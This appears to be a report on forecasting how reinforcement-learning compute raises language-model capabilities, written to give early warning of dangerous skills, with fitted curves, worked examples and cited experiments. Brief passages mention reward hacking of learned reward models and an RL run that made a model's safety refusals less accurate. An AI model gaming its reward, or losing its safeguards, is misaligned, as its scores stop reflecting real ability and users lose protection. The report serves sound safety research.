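# Forecasting Capability Gains from Reinforcement-Learning Compute for Early Warning

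## Reinforcement-learning post-training and what an early warning must predict

Reinforcement-learning (RL) post-training takes place after a language model has learned from a large body of text. The developer has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers used this method to build the "reasoning models" that began to appear in 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they solve far more mathematics and programming problems than earlier models.

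Developers have rapidly increased their RL compute, the computation they use for reinforcement-learning post-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase between o1 and its successor o3, and a similar leap between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. RL training could also give models skills that do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems. A developer would then want to know how much more RL compute would make the present model dangerous. For an early warning, the developer plots capability gains so far against RL compute, extends the curve to estimate when the model would become dangerous, and prepares safeguards before training reaches that point.

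### From pretraining to a reasoning model

In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large amount of text. This gives it broad knowledge but no particular habit of solving problems. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate worked examples. In the RL stage, the model writes its own solutions, and only their scores guide the training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) call this sequence the standard pipeline in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* and reproduced it at small scale with chess. They pretrained on human games, fine-tuned on synthetic reasoning traces, and ran RL on puzzles with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

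Developers vary the order of training stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, and R1, which alternated between SFT and RL. The starting model is the model that enters RL, whichever stages came before.

The reward source, which scores each attempt, was mostly simple for R1-Zero. For mathematics, an automatic checker looked for the final answer in a set place and compared it with the known answer. For code, the checker ran the model's program against test cases. Answers in the required format earned a second reward of equal weight. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because a model under heavy RL learns to score well on them without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking.

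RL made its first large gains in mathematics and code largely because results in those fields are easy to check. A 2025 essay from the research organisation Epoch AI contrasts a mathematical proof, which software can verify, with a robot arm loading a dishwasher, where one attempt can take several minutes and yields a single score.

### One training step on one problem

For example, a model might write sixteen solutions to a competition problem whose answer is a single number. The solutions differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. A program checks each final answer and scores the solution 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four are right, the average score is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each score gives the solution's "advantage", which is +0.75 for a right solution and −0.25 for a wrong one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used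 to train R1-Zero, also divides by the standard deviation of the sixteen scores, here 0.43, which turns the advantages into about +1.73 and −0.58.

The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the four right solutions and lowers the probability of those in the twelve wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. A clipping rule limits the gain from moving the probabilities further in one update. Nobody grades the intermediate reasoning, so a right answer reached by a bad argument earns full credit.

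If all sixteen attempts had succeeded, or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the problem would contribute nothing to the update. The model therefore learns only from problems it sometimes solves. This makes the starting model important. It is also one reason to expect gains to flatten, because as the model masters a fixed set of problems, fewer of them contribute to the update.

In practice, a step covers many problems. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, using 32 problems per step and sixteen attempts per problem. That is 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million in total. Khatri and colleagues used 48 problems per step, or 768 attempts.

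### Counting compute and measuring skill

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides most of the work in such a step into generating the attempts, updating the model and scoring the answers. Researchers measure the total in different units. Khatri and colleagues use GPU-hours, the running time of the processors. By their figures, R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Shen and colleagues count floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations, which lets them put pretraining and RL on one scale. DeepSeek-AI plots its results against training steps, each of which is one update of the model.

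These units have no fixed conversion rate. A GPU-hour provides more computation on a faster chip or when the software keeps the chip busier, and a training step takes more computation when answers are longer. A curve that looks regular when plotted against steps can therefore bend when plotted against GPU-hours, so a forecast has to use one unit throughout or convert carefully.

For the vertical axis, developers need tasks that the model has not practised on. Khatri and colleagues randomly held out 1,000 problems from the mathematics collection they used for training. Every 100 training steps, they had the model attempt each held-out problem sixteen times. The average pass rate estimates pass@1, the share of tasks that the model solves in one attempt.

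A related measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts. The gap between the two can be wide. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 programming problems; it solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. To estimate pass@k for a problem they generated n attempts, counted the c correct ones, and computed

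pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the problem above, with four right answers in sixteen, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 495/1820, or 73%.

Pass@1 and pass@k do not always rise together under RL. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, pass@1 kept rising with RL, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) most often found that pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell below the starting model's level, especially in mathematics. Both rose on BoxNet, a task that one of the starting models rarely solved in one attempt. RL on mathematics raised that model's BoxNet pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The choice of measure matters for a warning because pass@1024 better reflects the chances of an attacker who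 can try a thousand times and see which attempt worked. A chart of pass@1 could overstate or understate that attacker's gain.

Developers can also raise a model's score after training by using more inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer. The model can write a longer solution, or write several and return the most common answer. Before RL, models such as the original GPT-4 gained little from longer thinking, according to Epoch AI. During RL, R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 papers of AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer across samples raised the score to 86.7% with no further training.

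RL compute and inference compute are hard to separate, because R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer as RL went on. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and performance jumped. Extending the curve from step 8,000 would have missed the jump, for a reason unrelated to the amount of RL. Forecasts need to state the length limit along with the RL compute.

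### The pretraining scaling law as a standard of comparison

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to the resources spent on it. The best-known example concerns pretraining, where the measure is loss: a number that falls as the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. In its basic form the law reads

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−α),

where C is compute, L∞ a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and α constants fitted to data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied such relations systematically for model size, data and compute.

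The returns are modest. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies that leave out the floor report an exponent of about 0.05. At that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. The law is useful to a forecaster because it is regular over a very wide range.

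The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives the best-known demonstration. OpenAI fitted the formula to small models trained with the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using partial results, and it was highly accurate. The extrapolation factor is the compute at which a forecast is checked divided by the largest compute used to fit it, and here it was at least 10,000.

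More recent work supports the result with smaller extrapolation factors and more detail. According to *About Delphi*, a page by the hosting company FriendliAI, the Marin team registered a forecast in advance for the largest run in its open set of models. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested a formula that lets model size and data interact. On runs that exceeded both the largest model and the largest data budget in the main fits, its average error was 0.7% on one collection of runs and 2.3% on another, compared with 5.2% and 2.5% for the widely used Chinchilla law, which treats model size and data as independent.

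These successes all concern loss, but a safety team cares about skills. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, but it left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. The company added that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", pointing to a reasoning test on which scores had fallen with scale until GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that on some tasks, performance starts to improve only once the loss drops below a threshold. Krajewski et al. (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict benchmark accuracy directly, extrapolating to training budgets up to 6.7 times larger. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence*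 (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since different regimes can have different slopes. The standard that RL forecasts have to match is therefore very high for loss but much lower for skills.

### Why RL may behave differently

In RL the model generates its own training data, so the data changes as the model does, whereas pretraining uses a fixed body of text. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, give this as one reason why RL may follow different scaling laws from pretraining, or may follow none. They add that pretraining loss has a clear meaning in information theory, while people design rewards ad hoc, so average reward need not rise smoothly as an agent learns.

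Zheng and colleagues' own experiments, on agents that learn to play two video-game environments, gave better results than that argument might suggest. Average reward did not extrapolate. The researchers then rated the same agents with Elo scores, as in chess, by counting how often one agent outscored another on the same game instances. Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the trend held at a hundred times the compute. Even so, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute in one of the two environments, and they conclude that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary RL environments. They used small image-processing networks and a single algorithm, so for language models the results are only a caution about which measure to choose.

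Language models also differ in how they are scored. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so its curve must flatten somewhere, and Khatri and colleagues fit a saturating formula instead of a power law. People also choose a limited number of tasks. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more RL compute meant more passes over the same problems.

Smooth, stable and predictable mean different things in this literature. A curve is smooth if the score changes gradually with compute. A recipe, meaning all the algorithmic choices in a run, is stable if repeated runs end close together and none collapses during training. Khatri and colleagues ran their recipe three times, and the fitted ceilings agreed to within 0.02. A curve is predictable if a formula fitted to its early part matches later measurements.

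None of these properties guarantees another. Several formulas with quite different ceilings fit a smooth curve that is still climbing. R1-Zero's jump at step 8,200 would presumably recur in any repeat with the same schedule, so the recipe would be stable even though the curve is neither smooth nor predictable from its early part. Zheng and colleagues studied agents whose progress was predictable in Elo but not in average reward, so predictability depends on the measure used.

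### The forecast as a chain of four links

An early warning must correctly predict how much RL compute the developer will use, what score on the training tasks that compute will produce, what dangerous capability corresponds to that score, and how much time remains to act. Each prediction depends on the one before it.

The developer controls **future compute**, but the more it grows, the further the forecast must extrapolate. A leap like the one from o1 to o3 implies an extrapolation factor above ten, and the starting model may change in between. Khatri and colleagues checked their forecasts at factors of two to three. They fitted one run up to 50,000 GPU-hours and checked the forecast up to 100,000. For a run on a larger model, they fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked up to 45,000.

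The evidence is strongest for **training score**. Both of those runs stayed close to the extended curve. But Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to their own runs and found that reliability varied with the mixture of training tasks and the domain tested.

**Dangerous capability.** A developer who trains a model on mathematics and code may want to know how skilled it is at cyberattacks, which held-out mathematics problems don't measure. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on identical mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Khatri and colleagues found that held-out scores correlated with outside benchmarks, but in runs with small batches the benchmark scores stalled while the held-out score kept rising. So even a perfect forecast of the training score can fail to predict the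 dangerous skill.

If RL compute doubles every d months and the forecast curve puts the dangerous capability level at R times present compute, the developer has d × log₂(R) months to prepare. In a hypothetical example, compute doubles every four months and the curve puts the danger point at eight times present compute, so the developer expects to have twelve months. If the true danger point is four times present compute, the developer has only eight months, and safeguards that take ten months to build would be two months late. Company safety frameworks tie safeguards to capability levels, so they have to allow for errors of this size.

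## Fitting a saturating curve to one training run

Most of the evidence that a developer can forecast a training score comes from one set of experiments. Khatri and colleagues, who did much of the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL runs. They fitted a formula to the early part of a run, extended the curve, and kept training to see whether the scores followed it.

### The formula

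The formula gives the pass rate on held-out tasks after C GPU-hours of RL:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting model's pass rate, and A is the ceiling, which lies between 0 and 1. A − R0 is the gain that unlimited RL compute could bring. The formula multiplies this gain by a fraction that rises from 0 at the start of training towards 1. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain. B is a positive exponent that sets how steeply the pass rate rises around that midpoint and how soon it approaches the ceiling. The four numbers describe one starting model trained on one set of data.

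Suppose R0 is 0.20, A is 0.60, Cmid is 2,500 GPU-hours and B is 2. The starting score, R0, is invented, but the other three values are close to those Khatri and colleagues fitted to their standard run.

- At 2,500 GPU-hours, (2,500/2,500)² is 1, so R = 0.20 + 0.40/2 = 0.40.
- At 5,000 GPU-hours, (2,500/5,000)² is 0.25, so R = 0.20 + 0.40/1.25 = 0.52.
- At 10,000 GPU-hours, (2,500/10,000)² is 0.0625, so R = 0.20 + 0.40/1.0625 = 0.576.

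The first doubling of compute adds 12 points and the second adds fewer than 6. A third, to 20,000 GPU-hours, would add fewer than 2. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve is a sigmoid that rises slowly at first, climbs fastest at the midpoint, and then levels off.

This shape is plausible because the model learns only from problems it sometimes solves. Cheng and colleagues derived the formula from a simplified theory in which RL changes how often a model picks each of the solution strategies it already has. Their derivation covers a single training problem and a limited range of compute. It helps explain why the formula fits well within such a range, but doesn't guarantee a good fit beyond it.

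### From a training run to a fitted curve

Khatri and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on worked solutions, removing any material that overlapped with two mathematics tests they planned to use later. For RL they used Polaris-53K, a public collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A right final answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. The model had up to 12,288 tokens for its reasoning and 2,048 for its solution. A typical run used 80 Nvidia GB200 processors, 64 to generate attempts and 16 to update the model.

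Each point on the curve averages 16,000 attempts, sixteen at each of the 1,000 held-out Polaris problems. If the attempts are independent, chance variation in the answers gives each point a standard error of at most 0.4 percentage points. Every point uses the same 1,000 problems, so an unusually easy or hard selection would shift the whole curve without making it jagged. Individual points are therefore fairly precise, but even the longest run supplied only about 75 of them.

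The team left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. This was roughly one pass through the training problems, during which the pass rate rose steeply and almost linearly. In the less stable recipes, the score then often stalled for a while. A later cut-off would have left too few points, and an earlier one often included noisy data. The team chose 1,500 by trial and called it a heuristic.

Fitting A, B and Cmid together was difficult, so the team searched a grid. They tried every ceiling A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, each with 100 evenly spaced midpoints Cmid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. A standard routine found the best B for each pair, and they kept the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors.

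The result depended little on where the fit began. For the longest run, fits ending at 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645 whether they started at 0, 1,500 or 5,000. A fit to the whole run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours, gave 0.655.

### Why the authors rejected a power law

For a pass rate, the power law that pretraining researchers use would read

R(C) = A − D/C^B,

where D is a constant. At high compute the two formulas nearly coincide, because the sigmoid turns into this power law, with D = (A − R0) × Cmid^B, once C is much larger than Cmid. In the illustration above, the power law gives 0.575 at 10,000 GPU-hours, against the sigmoid's 0.576. At 2,500 GPU-hours it gives 0.20 where the sigmoid gives 0.40, and at 1,250 it gives −1.0, which no pass rate can be.

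Anyone who fits a power law therefore has to discard the early points, and an RL run has few to spare. Keeping too many can make the fitted ceiling much too high. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the power law to their longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the fitted ceiling was 1.0, a perfect score. Starting at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered it to 0.74, but the real curve levelled off near 0.65. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to the high-compute part of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave a ceiling of 0.645 from both of the wider windows.

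The grid capped the sigmoid's ceiling at 0.80, so the sigmoid could not have overshot as far as the power law did. But the cap did not produce the result, because the fitted ceiling of 0.645 is well inside the grid. A safety team that relied on the power law would have prepared for a model that could solve every problem of this kind, when the run was about to stall at two in three.

### The forecasts and how hard they were

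The team tested the forecasts at three scales. The smallest was the standard 8B experiments, which included the three repeats of the same recipe. One of the two longest runs used the 8B model with a batch of 2,048 instead of the usual 768. The other used Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. They report that the later scores stayed close to the extended curves at all three scales.

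The table lists where each fit ended and how far the team checked it. The formula and the published parameters also show how much of each run's gain was left to forecast:

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Checked up to (GPU-hours) | Extrapolation factor | Fitted ceiling | Share of gain made by end of fit | Share of gain made by end of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard batch | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2.0 | 0.610 | 90% | 97% |
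| 8B, large batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2.0 | 0.645 | 93% | 98% |
| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 2.8 | 0.710 | 90% | 98% |

In each test, the model had made at least nine-tenths of its gain before the forecast began. Because a starting score cannot be below zero, the remaining rise was at most about 4 points for the standard 8B run, 3 points for the large-batch run and 6 points for Scout. A forecast of no further change would have been off by no more than these amounts.

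The tests show that a run that has flattened can continue to at least twice its compute without collapsing or starting a second climb. That was far from certain, as several older recipes broke down much earlier. But the tests are weak evidence about forecasting from the steep part of the curve, where a developer would most want a warning. Each fit ended at three to five times the midpoint. For the longest run, the team varied where the fitting window began, but every window they reported for the sigmoid ended at 50,000 GPU-hours or later. A fit that stopped at 11,000 GPU-hours, near the midpoint, and still predicted the score at 100,000 would have been much stronger evidence.

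The extrapolation factors also limit how much warning a developer gets. If RL compute doubles every four months, a factor of two gives four months' warning and a factor of 2.8 gives six.

### What a margin of 0.02 means for a threshold

RL runs vary even when the recipe stays the same. Khatri and colleagues used the 0.02 margin from their three repeats to judge whether two recipes really differ. An error of 0.02 is small for that purpose but can be large for an early warning.

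A safety team starts from a score that worries it and asks how much compute will produce that score. Solving the formula for C gives

C = Cmid × ((R − R0) / (A − R))^(1/B).

With the illustrative values, the model reaches 0.55 at about 6,600 GPU-hours and 0.59 at about 15,600. The term A − R shrinks towards zero as the worrying score nears the ceiling, so small errors in A have a growing effect. If the true ceiling is 0.62 and the other values are unchanged, the model reaches 0.59 at about 9,000 GPU-hours, little more than half the forecast. If the true ceiling is 0.58, it never reaches 0.59. The effect is smaller for a threshold of 0.55, which the model reaches at about 5,600 GPU-hours with a ceiling of 0.62 and about 8,500 with a ceiling of 0.58.

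A curve that predicts scores to within two points can still be badly wrong about when a model will cross a threshold. The forecast is much more dependable when the threshold is well below the curve's ceiling, though the model then crosses it earlier in the run.

### Code, AIME and the limits of held-out problems

To see whether the formula works beyond mathematics, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8B model on mathematics and programming problems together and tracked a separate held-out score for each. The later scores again followed the extended curves. The fitted ceiling was 0.615 for code and 0.595 for mathematics, which is within the margin of the 0.610 from training on mathematics alone.

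The code curve reached its midpoint sooner than the mathematics curve, at about 1,700 GPU-hours against 2,900. But its exponent was only 1.09, against 2.05, so it approached its ceiling much more slowly. By the formula, code needs about 12,600 GPU-hours to make 90% of its gain, and mathematics needs about 8,500. A developer who watched only the early weeks of such a run might expect code to level off first. The team called these results preliminary and suggested a fuller study of different training mixtures.

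They also tested the models on the 2024 AIME, which was not part of the training collection. Scores rose consistently with RL compute, and Scout did substantially better than the 8B model. This is evidence that the gains were not confined to Polaris problems, but it is weaker evidence for forecasting because the published fitted parameters cover only the held-out curves. One year's AIME has 30 problems, so a change on a single problem can move the score by up to 3.3 points. Like Polaris, the AIME tests mathematics with checkable answers.

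The team deliberately chose held-out problems from the training collection, as pretraining researchers do. They think outside benchmarks may not be the right measure for studying predictable scaling. Their choice is a reasonable way to find a regular curve, but it does not measure the dangerous skill.

### Forecasts only for stable recipes

When the ceiling is above the starting score, the formula's curve only rises, so it cannot describe a run that gets worse, as several did. The recipe Khatri and colleagues started from became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000.

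They traced much of the trouble to truncation, which is when the system cuts off an attempt that exceeds the length limit. With the standard batch, once 10% to 15% of attempts were truncated, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. Their final recipe, ScaleRL, forces a model that has reasoned for too long to stop and give an answer. With this recipe, truncation stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training in the 8B runs and below 2% throughout the Scout run. A developer who relies on a fitted curve can monitor the truncation rate for signs that performance is about to depart from the curve.

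ScaleRL follows the curve partly because the team was looking for a recipe that would. They wrote that their main aim was to find which design choices scale reliably and to design an algorithm that behaves predictably, more than to forecast a fixed recipe. Their successful forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how often an arbitrary recipe would follow the curve.

For safety, a change of recipe is more serious than a collapse, which leaves the model weaker than forecast. Khatri and colleagues stress in their ICLR slides that longer training cannot make up for a recipe with a low ceiling. A developer whose run is stalling therefore has a strong reason to switch to a better recipe, and the old forecast does not cover the new one.

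### Criticism, later uses and an independent test

Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter article that appeared the week after the paper, called it the first definitive work on scaling RL. The article said that pretraining laws help a developer configure a large run in advance, while the RL curves mainly help choose which algorithm to run for longer. It also noted that the study did not vary the training data or explain how to choose a starting model. Interconnects reported that 8B models can already solve most Polaris-type problems after simple supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, so harder problems might behave differently. It called for a study that reproduces the trends on other kinds of data.

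Later papers have used the formula for other purposes. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fits it to RL runs that follow different amounts of supervised fine-tuning, and treats the ceiling as dependent on that amount. *EdgeBench* (2026) fits the same shape to AI agents' scores over hours of work on a task, with no RL compute involved. When scores were averaged over 134 tasks, the curve fit very closely for all five models tested, and the fitting error shrank as more tasks were included in the average. An average can therefore look very regular even when the single skill that concerns a safety team does not.

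*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the formula to self-play training and measures compute by the number of answers the model generates. As in the original study, the earliest points disproportionately affected the fitted values. The paper advises caution about ceilings within 1.1% of one another, and treats the fitted ceiling as a supplement to long runs, not a replacement for them, when comparing algorithms.

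Cheng and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent test. They trained Qwen3-14B, a model from a different family, on a different collection of mathematics problems, and added 5,000 programming problems in a second run. They fitted the sigmoid to the first 200 steps and checked it at step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Their task was also harder than that of Khatri and colleagues, since they forecast scores on five outside benchmarks instead of held-out training problems.

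The forecasts worked well for the mathematics benchmarks and for the average over all five benchmarks, but were less reliable for coding and planning. Scores levelled off much as the sigmoid predicted in the run with programming problems, but in the run on mathematics alone, a log-linear curve, which has no ceiling, predicted the later scores better. The formula worked for a different team, model and dataset at about the same extrapolation factor as before, but not for every skill.

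The fitted ceilings were much less reliable than the short-range forecasts. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, RL on mathematics alone raised the score from 29.4% to 35.3% in 200 steps, but the best-fitting sigmoid had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. For the run with programming problems, the LiveCodeBench ceiling was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. The model had already reached 36.7%, so it could still gain nearly 12 points according to the first fit but just over 1 according to the second.

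## What the early part of a curve does not settle

The two LiveCodeBench ceilings, 48.5% and 38.0%, came from the same scores. Such disagreements are common when a run's scores have not begun to flatten, because scores from before that point contain very little information about the ceiling.

### One early curve, many ceilings

Well below the midpoint, the term (Cmid/C)^B is much larger than 1, and the saturating formula is close to

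R(C) ≈ R0 + (A − R0) × (C/Cmid)^B.

Early in the curve, the ceiling A and the midpoint Cmid affect the score only through the quantity (A − R0)/Cmid^B. A fit to early data can estimate this quantity, but not A and Cmid separately. If B is 1, doubling both the total gain and the midpoint leaves the early curve almost unchanged, so a low ceiling reached with less compute looks the same as a high ceiling reached with more.

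The ambiguity can last until the midpoint because the exponent B is also unknown. Suppose a model starts at 0.20 and follows a curve with a ceiling of 0.70, an exponent of 1 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours. A second curve with the same starting point, a ceiling of 1.0, an exponent of 0.84 and a midpoint of 24,400 GPU-hours stays within 0.7 percentage points of the first from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours. That gap is not much larger than the chance error in one of Khatri and colleagues' measurements. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the curves are 16 percentage points apart.

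If a model has reached 45% and is still improving, its ceiling must be above 45%, but its early scores don't rule out a ceiling near 100%.

Many runs stop before their curves settle. *PRISM* (2026), a study of an extra training stage between pretraining and RL, found that many RL curves on mathematics and programming tests were still rising late in training, or oscillating around a rising average. Several models were still improving noticeably after hundreds of steps.

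### The log-linear curve

Researchers whose runs end before performance plateaus often fit a log-linear curve, which has no ceiling to estimate. Shen and colleagues did so for their chess models, and Meta reported log-linear gains for its Muse Spark model.

The log-linear curve is the tangent to the saturating curve when the horizontal axis is the logarithm of compute. To derive it, let x = ln(C/Cmid), which is zero at the midpoint. The saturating formula becomes

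R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + e^(−Bx)).

At x = 0 the fraction 1/(1 + e^(−Bx)) equals 1/2 and its slope is B/4. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve near a point by its tangent there, then gives

R(C) ≈ (R0 + A)/2 + (A − R0) × (B/4) × ln(C/Cmid).

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, about 0.58 × B × (A − R0).

The tangent at the midpoint fits unusually well nearby because the curve has no curvature there. The error is roughly (A − R0) × (Bx)³/48, so it grows with the cube of the distance from the midpoint. With an exponent of 1, the error a factor of two from the midpoint is 0.7% of the total gain.

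The table compares the curves from the example above. The log-linear curve is the tangent to the saturating curve with the 0.70 ceiling, and the last column shows the rival curve with a ceiling of 1.0.

| RL compute (thousand GPU-hours) | Saturating, ceiling 0.70 | Log-linear | Saturating, ceiling 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.367 | 0.363 | 0.367 |
| 10 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.457 |
| 20 | 0.533 | 0.537 | 0.567 |
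| 100 | 0.655 | 0.738 | 0.813 |
| 1,000 | 0.695 | 1.026 | 0.966 |

Between 5,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours, the saturating curve and its log-linear tangent differ by less than half a point, so no realistic measurements would tell them apart. At 100,000 GPU-hours, they differ by 8 points. The tangent passes the true ceiling at about 74,000 GPU-hours, and at a million it gives an impossible pass rate above 1.

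The choice of curve also changes the date of a warning. If a score of 0.68 would worry the developer, the log-linear curve reaches it at 63,000 GPU-hours and the saturating curve at 240,000. With compute doubling every four months, the two warnings would come nearly eight months apart.

The log-linear curve never flattens, but it is the cautious choice only after the midpoint of the saturating curve. The saturating curve's slope is (A − R0) × B × q(1 − q), where q is the share of the total gain already made. When q is 0.1, the slope is just over a third of its value at the midpoint. A log-linear curve fitted that early would predict too little gain, and the warning would come late.

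### Fits that agreed and forecasts that did not

Cheng and colleagues compared the two shapes on the two Qwen runs described in the previous section. They trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT for 200 steps each on 48,000 mathematics problems. At each step, the model made sixteen attempts at each of 512 problems, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts over the run. The second Qwen run used programming problems, and the reward was the fraction of ten tests that the model's program passed.

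They fitted both curves to the two Qwen runs up to step 200, then continued training to step 350. This took 75% more steps but nearly doubled the GPU-hours, because the model's answers had grown longer. They tracked five outside benchmarks: three mathematics tests, LiveCodeBench, and ACPBench, which tests planning.

Within the fitted range, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. R², the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for, ranged from about 0.85 to 0.99 across the ten combinations of run and benchmark, and the two curves' values never differed by more than 0.04. The saturating curve fitted slightly better in seven of the ten, as expected, since it has three adjustable parameters and the log-linear curve has two.

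The curve that fitted the early scores more closely did not reliably give the better forecast. In the run on mathematics alone, the saturating curve fitted more closely on four of the five benchmarks, but the log-linear curve forecast the run better. Scores flattened in the run with programming problems. There, the log-linear curve fitted ACPBench slightly better up to step 200 but then overpredicted the scores by a growing margin.

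On AIME 2025, the run on mathematics alone had reached 25.2% by step 200. The saturating fit had a ceiling of 26.2%, which left 1 point to gain, while the log-linear slope implied a gain of 2.7 points for each doubling of compute. Telling the two shapes apart therefore required detecting a difference of about 2 points on a test with 30 problems. The experiment shows that the better shape can vary between runs, but a twofold extension is only weak evidence of how far either would hold.

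The fitted ceilings were equally fragile on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that the model had nearly mastered. After 200 steps, the two Qwen runs scored 87.4% and 88.3%. The fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, for the run on mathematics alone, and 90.4% for the run that included programming problems. Cheng and colleagues write that these values do not establish long-run ceilings.

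They attribute the brittle forecasts for coding and planning to noisy training. The average over the five benchmarks was smoother than some individual curves, and they caution that a good fit to the average does not mean each benchmark is predictable.

### Gains and losses outside mathematics

Cheng and colleagues also tested the Qwen and Gemma models on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, before RL and after 200 steps.

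| Benchmark | Skill tested | Qwen before | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics and code | Gemma before | Gemma, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests | Programming | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
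| ToolUse | Calling software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| HaluEval | Spotting false answers | 35.8 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| WildJailbreak | Accuracy of refusals | 29.4 | 21.0 | 24.7 | 27.3 | 25.6 |

After RL on identical mathematics problems, the two models moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 outside benchmarks. Qwen gained on eight and lost on six, while Gemma gained on four and lost on ten. Adding programming problems to the training mixture raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 by a further 13 points. Both models also refused less accurately on the two safety benchmarks, so RL on mathematics can weaken a safeguard while improving a skill.

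For comparison, the team fine-tuned both models on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model's scores then fell on ten of the 14 outside benchmarks, and Gemma's fell on all 14. In this experiment, RL caused less forgetting than imitation, but it still caused some.

Some of the drops in score may not reflect lost skill. In one ToolUse problem, Qwen made the correct call both before and after RL, but after RL it went on to simulate further conversation and repeat the call, and the grader marked it wrong. A developer who read only the score would underestimate what the model could do with a different prompt.

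Success rates on individual problems changed much more than the averages. Gemma failed a BoxNet problem that requires a plan for delivering three coloured boxes in all 1,024 attempts before RL, and solved it in 749 of 1,024 after training on mathematics alone. Qwen solved one CodeContests problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts before RL on mathematics and code, but in none afterwards, because every program it wrote was too slow. Its overall pass@1 on CodeContests rose from 19.7% to 31.6% in the same run. A curve of average scores would not show either change.

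### Strategies that RL makes more or less likely
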